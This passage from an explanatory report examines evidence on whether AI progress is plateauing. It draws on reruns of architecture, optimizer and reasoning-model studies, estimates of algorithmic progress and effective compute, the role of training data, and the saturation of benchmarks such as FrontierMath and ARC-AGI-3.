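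Even this count is uncertain, because it rests on a standard deviation from only three runs. Zhao's group also report a t-test for Softpick that accounts for the small number of runs. It gives a 0.53% probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large, above the corrected threshold of 0.26%.

The group then trained some of the models again with three billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, although different settings might have prevented this. Seven other promising changes, including two whose results had been within the noise at the smaller size, beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same single run of the larger baseline, so if that run scored unusually low, all seven gains would look too large. But if the noise is the same as at the smaller size, even the smallest gain is about three times the typical chance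 difference between two runs. Several of the changes probably help a little, and the strict threshold at the smaller size hid the benefit.

The verdict also depended on the measure used. One change, Sigmoid Attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Ranking by loss alone would have placed it close to the baseline.

### Faster training

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Most language models are trained with AdamW, and researchers have repeatedly claimed that their replacements for it train up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these replacements with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

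They measured speed by the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that a model must read to reach a given loss:

speedup = tokens needed with AdamW / tokens needed with the new optimizer

If AdamW needs 28 billion tokens and a rival needs 20 billion, the speedup is 1.4×.

Wen's group tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the value that worked best, and repeated the process until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model. Separate tuning mattered because even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

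Many papers that announced faster optimizers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen's group found that adjusting just one of these settings, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Tuning AdamW better could therefore produce a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole blocks of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast on small models, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest when the researchers trained it on eight times the usual amount of data. These speedups are measured in tokens, so they leave out the extra computation in each step, which a good implementation can keep below 10%. An overhead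 close to 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1× speedup.

Researchers who compare optimizers before training ends may also misjudge which is better. The learning rate normally falls towards the end of training, and as it falls, one optimizer can overtake another, sometimes more than once.

A separate rerun by Semenov and colleagues in the same year found that an optimizer called Mars beat Muon, whereas Wen's group found the reverse. Wen's group attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. The two teams also searched different ranges of learning rates. Because two careful studies disagreed, neither ranking is safe to apply outside the conditions of its own experiments.

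The small advantage was enough for at least one major developer, the maker of the Chinese large language model Kimi K2, to train its model with a variant of Muon. Wen's results do not settle whether that choice helped, because they stop at 1.2 billion parameters and the trend beyond that size is unknown.

### Small reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined newer research on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek released such models in late 2024 and early 2025. Other researchers then tried to improve small public models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and usually tested them on problems from mathematics competitions.

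AIME 2024, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Language models also choose their words partly at random. When Hochlehnert's group ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, scores on this test varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to eight points, as did changing a setting that controls how many unlikely words a model may consider. Changing another setting, which controls randomness more directly, changed scores by up to 15 points.

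Published papers differed on all these conditions. Some reported the average of 64 attempts at each question and others a single attempt. Hochlehnert's group recommends at least ten runs, which made the averages much more stable. But 30 questions are still a small sample of mathematics. If a model answers 30% of them correctly, its score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and repeating the same questions can remove only the part of that error that comes from the model's random choices.

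When the models were tested under the same conditions, many of the reported gains vanished. Most of the smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, started from one that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger model, R1. Further reinforcement learning brought them little or no statistically significant improvement. It worked better on models that had not been trained on R1's reasoning, but these often still did worse than versions trained on worked examples. Models trained by reinforcement learning also did worse on the following year's competition, which suggests that some researchers had tuned their methods too closely to the older questions. One model, OpenReasoner-Zero, was a consistent exception.

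The study shows that many reported improvements to small models were small enough to be explained by random variation. It is much weaker evidence on whether reasoning models in general had stopped improving. The starting model had already learned much of what it could from R1, so the experiments tested whether a modest amount of extra training could add more, not whether reinforcement learning works at the scale leading companies use. The paper describes reasoning as central to nearly all frontier systems.

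### Predicting what a gene does

Biologists want to predict how a cell will respond when they switch a gene off or make it more active, because testing every gene and every pair of genes would take too long. To do this, several groups have built foundation models, large networks that learn from measurements of millions of cells before researchers apply them to particular tasks.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple methods. The task was to predict how active a cell's genes would be after one or two of them were changed. None of the seven did better than the simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar conclusion using their own simple method in *Simple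 controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

The choice of baseline helps explain how the neural networks earned their reputation. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the best-known networks. For changes to a single gene, the paper compared it with an older network, with a prediction that nothing would change, and with a method that inferred which genes regulate which others and then calculated how the change would spread along those links. It did not compare the network with a prediction of the average response to all the gene changes in the training data.

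*Systema*, a later evaluation on ten datasets, did include that average, which performed about as well as GEARS and two other networks. The average uses no information about which gene the biologists changed, but it can still score well if cells respond similarly to many different changes. In that case, a high score is poor evidence that a model has learned the effects of changing any particular gene.

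Other researchers took up the criticism. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which presents a newer network, uses the linear method of Ahlmann-Eltze's group as a baseline. Simple methods also remain competitive on a related task, predicting how an unfamiliar group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports success at this task on four datasets.

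*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, lists many comparisons in which foundation models failed to beat linear methods, but also several newer ones that use other measures and find areas where the models do better. It says the "jury is still out" on the question. Either way, this is a weak example of a plateau, because neural networks had not clearly overtaken simple methods on this task, so there was no earlier run of progress that could have levelled off.

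### From failed methods to a plateau

The best case for reading reruns as signs of a wider plateau comes from the Transformer studies, because today's language models depend on that design. If researchers propose dozens of changes and only a handful work, good ideas may seem to be running out.

But the share of ideas that fail is different from the rate of progress. Developers keep the few changes that work, so their baseline can improve even if most new ideas fail in every rerun. Zhao's baseline already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the winners from 2021, so a new idea in 2026 had to beat a better baseline than Narang's. To measure that improvement, someone would have to train baselines from different years side by side, which neither study did.

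Equal conditions also exclude much of what drives progress. A rerun holds network size and the amount of data fixed, so it cannot detect gains that appear only at scale. Brigato's group, for instance, studied a task whose rules forbid training on outside images, although they credit such training on massive datasets with many recent advances in computer vision. A rerun on small models can also overstate a method's value. The advantage of Wen's fastest optimizers, for example, shrank as models grew.

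Like the studies in Hutson's report, the newer reruns are not a random sample of the field. Hochlehnert's group began theirs because they had noticed a growing number of inconsistent claims about reasoning. They also list earlier studies in which simple methods beat the results of months of reported progress, on topics such as continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The list shows that the problem is common, but not how many claims in other areas would hold up if rerun. Even Zhao's group, who covered a broad range of changes, describe their selection as neither complete nor random. A fair estimate would require rerunning methods from papers drawn at random from all of machine learning.

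Defenders of these studies can accept all this and still reply that small verified gains show where research effort is being wasted. Such waste makes progress slower than it could be, but it does not show that progress is slowing down. There is good evidence of the waste. Dahl and colleagues cite a list of well over a hundred training algorithms, most of them published within seven years, and note that the vast majority of researchers never use any of them. Improving AdamW's learning rate helped more than switching from a well-tuned AdamW to any of the ten newer optimizers. On small image datasets, tuning a plain classifier would likewise have improved results more than most of the specialised methods did.

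Small gains can still matter. Wen and colleagues report that the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, accounted for more than 95% of DeepSeek V3's training cost. A true speedup of 1.1× would cut the cost of that stage by about 9%, if it held for a model that large and added little computation to each step.

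## Studies that separate better algorithms from more computing power

The companies that build frontier models can keep improving them even when most new methods fail, partly because they also train with more computing power every year. To find out how much of the improvement comes from better methods and how much from more computing power, researchers express both contributions in units of computing power.

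*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers once needed C₁ operations to reach a certain score and now need only C₂, their methods have become more efficient by a factor of

G = C₁ / C₂

*Effective compute* is the computing power that developers actually use, multiplied by this gain:

effective compute = G × C

Suppose that each year methods become three times as efficient and developers use four times as much computing power. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12 a year. After three years, matching the latest result with the original methods would take 12³ = 1,728 times the original computing power. If methods then stopped improving but computing power kept growing at the same rate, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year.

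These rates are roughly realistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and a 2024 study estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. Together, these figures imply that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate of about tenfold.

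### What each improvement costs

Effective compute describes what goes into a model, and a large increase in it may improve performance only slightly. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much performance improves as computing power increases. They searched 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image recognition, translation and answering questions, but many gave no details of the computing power used.

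The best data came from ImageNet, a test in which systems name the object in a photograph. Thompson's group plotted the error rate of each model against the computation its network needed, and found that

computation ∝ (1 / error rate)⁹

With an exponent of 9, halving the error rate takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the true factor could be between 128 and about 15,000. For object detection and translation, the exponent was around 50.

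Thompson's group then added a time trend to the ImageNet analysis to account for better algorithms. Three years of algorithmic improvement reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, better algorithms alone would take about eight years to halve the error.

The group concluded that progress along the same lines was rapidly becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". But progress can stay steady despite steep costs as long as the inputs grow exponentially. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the example above, a 512-fold increase takes two and a half years. With no algorithmic progress and only the fourfold growth in computing power, it takes four and a half. The warning was about how long anyone could keep paying, and the fivefold growth reported in 2026 suggests that the largest developers had not reached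 their limit.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a score and track how much computation it takes to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by reimplementing 15 popular image classifiers. By 2019, matching the score of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, took 44 times less computation than in 2012, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

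The measured pace of progress depends heavily on the chosen score. Old methods can reach an easy score with a little more computing power, so new methods look only slightly better. But old methods may never reach a hard score, however much computing power they use. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the choice of score could change the measured pace about tenfold.

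"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" fitted one statistical model to 124 image classifiers of different ages and sizes. It estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one network to another, averaging over every order in which the changes could have been made. Between AlexNet and a later network called ResNet50, better algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement and computing power for 35%. Between AlexNet and the much larger BiT-L, algorithms accounted for 41%, computing power for 47% and extra data for 12%.

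Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data.

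Ho's group then added time. They assumed that better methods act as if the model and its dataset had grown by a constant percentage each year:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates a and b add together, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years even if N and D stay the same. Fitting the model means finding the constants that best reproduce the losses of many real systems at once.

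A simplified case shows how a fall in loss becomes a rate of algorithmic progress. Imagine that ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 10%, and that models trained a year later with the same computing power have a 5% lower loss. A year of better methods is then worth

10^(ln 0.95 / ln 0.90) ≈ 3.1

times the computing power.

Ho's group fitted about 90 versions of their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using losses on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. In their preferred version, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). A conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

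Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical computing power grew about a millionfold over the same period and accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho's group did not observe a gain close to 22,000-fold between any two actual models and warned against relying on the extrapolation.

They also tested whether the pace had changed by estimating separate rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always faster, though usually only slightly. This is weak evidence against a general stall in methods when Hutson's report appeared, because they say their data could have missed a modest change.

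#### How the fit could mislead

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that methods differ between developers, who choose how much to spend partly according to how good their methods are. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with good methods use less data because they need less, the fit overestimates progress. In one of Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%.

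Whitfill suspects that Ho's group overestimated the rate of progress. In controlled experiments, the exponent β, which describes how quickly the loss falls with more data, was about 0.37, but Ho's group estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is the effect of time divided by the effect of resources, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

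### A few changes that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. In experiments called ablations, they took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same loss.

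The largest saving in computing power, 1.87×, came from moving a step called normalization earlier in each layer. Using AdamW instead of an older optimizer saved 1.67×, a newer way to encode word order saved 1.44×, and SwiGLU saved 1.17×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

Multiplying such savings overstates their combined effect. For four of the changes, multiplying the individual savings gives 3.55×, but when the group reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

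The LSTM, the main design before the Transformer, reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. All the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens raises the total to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

The group then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. After subtracting a fixed floor of 1.9, the loss fell in proportion to

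Transformer: C^(−0.093)

LSTM: C^(−0.067)

These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. An early-style Transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so the later improvements hardly changed how fast the loss fell with scale.

The other change that mattered more at scale was a new rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text. Under the older "Kaplan" rule from 2020, a developer with ten times the computing power would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the "Chinchilla" rule from 2022, both would become about 3.2 times as large. At large scales, following the older rule wastes more and more computing power. Gundlach's group calculated this gain from published formulas and does not know which rule many developers had followed.

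The table shows their estimates for a typical notable model's computing power in 2023. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho's group, and it is very uncertain. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in the table. When Gundlach's group changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Another way of extending the curves gave totals from 17× to about 2,000,000×. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain in all these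 variations, so that finding is more certain than the total.

#### Growth without new inventions

If Gundlach's group are right, measured algorithmic progress can continue after developers stop inventing better algorithms. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more computing power would pull further ahead of the LSTM every year. The group calculates that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but remains a constant two times as efficient as ordinary Transformers of the same date.

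Narang's and Zhao's groups retested architectures against a Transformer baseline, so their results could show little improvement even in years when efficiency relative to the LSTM was rising exponentially.

Much of the response has accepted that scale matters but disputed how much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that Gundlach's group may have understated its effect. The group treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a fixed 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with scale, one estimating 7× and the other 20× at large budgets. Using figures from an earlier version of the group's paper, Forethought also calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as budgets grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a fixed budget. Most of the fixed-budget gain came from the switch to the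 Transformer.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He called the extrapolation heroic but gave the argument about scale considerable weight. His best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including gains made after the first stage of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The uncertainty ranges in the studies he reviewed run from about 1.1× to 300×.

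Ho gives an example of how poor the data can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that pair implies a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a larger set of models, but its direct estimates of the yearly rise in capability at fixed training compute still ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, and it had too little data to check whether the gains depended on scale.

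### Better data

Ho's group could not tell whether models were learning more from the same text or developers were choosing better text. Beren Millidge argued for the second explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In his experience, better data had helped far more than most recent changes to network design. He made an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on good datasets.

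In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The earliest text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

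At Patel and Han's largest computing budget, newer text improved results as much as 12 times the computing power would have, and newer recipes as much as 3.7 times. These gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product of about 44×. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. They also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

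This does not contradict the finding that the Transformer dominated earlier gains, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the experiment begins after that switch. The experiment also measures benchmark scores, whereas Gundlach's group measured loss on ordinary web text. Choosing more educational text can improve a model's answers to exam questions without making it much better at predicting other web text.

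Steven Byrnes reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from a well-configured Transformer, better learning algorithms have saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he took nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests one way to break down that 600-fold saving:

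6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes takes the cost figures from Karpathy, but his breakdown is mostly a guess, apart from the hardware factor. He writes that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

Data could also become a limit. Most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from the same web archive, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. Synthetic text, which AI systems write to train other models, might extend the supply, but the experiment did not test it.

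### When rising costs would become a plateau

Algorithms may also be getting harder to improve. Developers can benefit only once from removing duplicated text from their training data or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of text, and the next gain may take more work. Economists call this falling research productivity, meaning that each researcher adds less to the growth rate than before.

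Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort, for which he uses the number of staff at leading AI companies:

r = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both rates are in logarithms and correspond to efficiency multiplying by about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. If 100 researchers produce one year's gain, an equal gain takes about 236 the next year and about 560 the year after. Productivity per researcher more than halves each year, but efficiency keeps growing at the same rate because companies keep hiring. The main reply to the argument from diminishing returns is therefore that rising inputs can offset falling productivity.

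An r of 1.07 means that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The yearly efficiency gain therefore depends on continued hiring. If staff numbers stopped growing, the gain would fall from 2.5× to about 1.9× in the first year, 1.5× in the second and 1.3× in the third, assuming researchers never duplicated one another's work.

The estimate of r is rough. Its 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52, and Tadepalli's efficiency figure is based mainly on the cost of running models, not training them. He lists earlier estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Companies could also replace some of the missing researchers with AI systems. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, this was enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power, though he says the 49% is not a probability.

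A halt in the growth of computing power would probably slow progress more. In the example at the start of this section, effective compute would lose its fourfold yearly growth from hardware, and the threefold gain from algorithms would also shrink if much of it depends on scale. At Forethought's 13-month doubling time, effective compute would grow about 1.9 times a year instead of 12 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a more extreme model, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training.

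Progress might also come from other sources. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers might also find another change as important as the Transformer. Rising costs would therefore make capabilities plateau only if spending on computing power or research levelled off and neither better data nor a major invention compensated.

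## Studies of benchmarks whose scores stop rising

Charts of benchmark scores are the most familiar way to show AI progress, and they all have to flatten eventually because no system can score above 100%. A model that already scores 96% on a test can gain only four more points on it, even if the company that makes it improves its models faster every year.

Faulty questions bring the flattening forward. Suppose a share e of the questions have a wrong answer in the key. A system that finds the true answer with probability p will then score about

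recorded score = p × (1 − e)

as long as it never happens to give the wrong answer that the key expects. If 10% of the key is wrong, four successive systems with true accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% will score 72%, 81%, 85.5% and about 88%. Their true error rate halves each time, but the recorded error rate falls only from 28% to 19%, 14.5% and 12%. Switching from accuracy to error rates or log-odds doesn't help here, because the faulty key produces an apparent slowdown in those units too.

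Some well-known tests have had far more faults than that. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, are at research level. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. In June it corrected 12 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the old version would have marked right answers to all 19 as wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 60%.

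### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly because large developers had reported scores on them repeatedly between 2022 and 2025. They recorded the five best scores on each benchmark and 14 properties that might affect saturation, such as its age, its size and whether its questions are public. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the gap that chance could produce on a test of n questions:

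SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the leading models are almost tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar's group calls saturation high when the index reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is about 0.92.

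That standard error is unusually large because the formula divides by √n instead of the usual n. Akhtar's group made this change so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, but it makes 500 questions count as only about 22. With the ordinary formula, the standard error for MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is "low" on the group's scale. The leading models would still be too close to separate with 95% confidence, so the main finding about MATH-500 still holds. The labels depend more on the formula, since only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands when the group used the full number of questions. The benchmarks' order changed little.

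By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. For two reasons, this does not mean that AI had stopped improving at half of what they test.

First, the index covers only half of the group's own definition, which also requires scores to be near the test's ceiling. The group lacks better information about the ceiling, so it uses the best score so far. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, therefore gets an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. The group describes this case as stagnation.

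Second, the index compares rival models at one moment, whereas a capability plateau concerns successive models. If five companies all improved their models at the same rapid pace, the models would tie every year and the index would stay high while the scores climbed. Tests that really are near their ceiling usually got there through fast progress. For example, the 2021 paper that introduced the problems behind MATH-500 reported a best score of 6.9%, from GPT-2.

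#### What makes a test last

Test designers often keep their questions secret to stop models from learning the answers. Akhtar's group found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with public and hidden data, but only four of the 60 had hidden data, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Using free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

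Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated: a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. A larger test is better at separating models with similar scores, but it doesn't leave more room for scores to rise.

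### Earlier studies of flat curves

Benchmark curves were already flattening before chatbots became popular. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only about half had results from at least three dates. For 654 benchmarks with longer histories, a clustering program sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

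According to Ott's group, a curve can go flat for three reasons: the technology has stopped improving, scores have reached the test's ceiling, or researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results. The curve's shape alone can't show which reason applies. A flat stretch is also a weak predictor of later scores. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) had jumped by the time the data ended, much as search scores did when BERT arrived, and some of the others may have jumped later.

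Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used results from the same website, up to November 2021, to forecast how much each new record would improve on the last. They borrowed their model from speedrunning, a hobby in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. In both fields, improvements tend to get smaller as records accumulate:

size of the t-th improvement ≈ A × t^β

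For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements in log-odds and estimated β at about −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first. Records approach a limit if β is below −1, because the improvements then shrink so fast that their sum is finite and the error rate never falls below some floor. If β is above −1, the sum grows without end and the error rate keeps falling towards zero. They therefore concluded that machine-learning benchmarks were "far from saturation".

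The model predicted the last improvement on 254 benchmarks reasonably well, with a mean error of 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. But it is poorly suited to detecting a plateau because it counts records instead of years, so five years without a record add nothing to the data. The fit also left out benchmarks with fewer than three improvements, so benchmarks that stalled almost immediately had no influence on β.

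Erdil and Sevilla also estimated that only about one in 50 records would be an improvement ten times larger than recent ones. Two recent benchmarks provide a rough check of this estimate.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese news report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in a single run. By September 2026, GPT-5 Pro's successor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 97.6%, AI systems had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, 2026).

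The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The June corrections gave later models credit for right answers that the old key might have rejected, so they may explain some of the rise. But they can't explain most of it, because GPT-5 Pro's 13% was far below even the 60% ceiling calculated above.

A harder test soon confirmed that the ceiling was a limit of the earlier test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five AI systems to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The systems had to work in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. This test is too hard to show which of those four is best, or whether any of them is better than a model from 2023.

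Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI system in March 2026 scored 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

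Part of this steepness comes from the scoring rule. For each level that a system completes, the foundation calculates

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

A system that takes five times as many moves as a person scores 4%, one that takes 2.5 times as many scores 16%, and one that takes 1.25 times as many scores 64%. An unfinished level scores zero, and the foundation stops any attempt that takes more than about five times as many moves as a person needs. Researchers could therefore miss much early progress, because a system that goes from failing a level to finishing it very slowly gains almost nothing.

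ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the setup. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An alternative setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With that help, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points more than on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, also with special help. The benchmark is thus saturated on the alternative setup, though scores on the standard one can still rise. Comparing a standard score from spring with an assisted one from autumn therefore exaggerates the progress in between.

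#### How the forecast held up

FrontierMath scores rose from 5% to 97.6%, which is about 6.6 units in log-odds. The typical first improvement in Erdil and Sevilla's data was about 0.2 units. Even allowing for occasional large jumps, their fitted values imply that an average benchmark would need roughly 140 successive records to rise that far. The FrontierMath test has 48 questions, so it can't have 140 different scores, and its steps must have been much larger than the model predicts. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, or 5.8 units, in less than six months.

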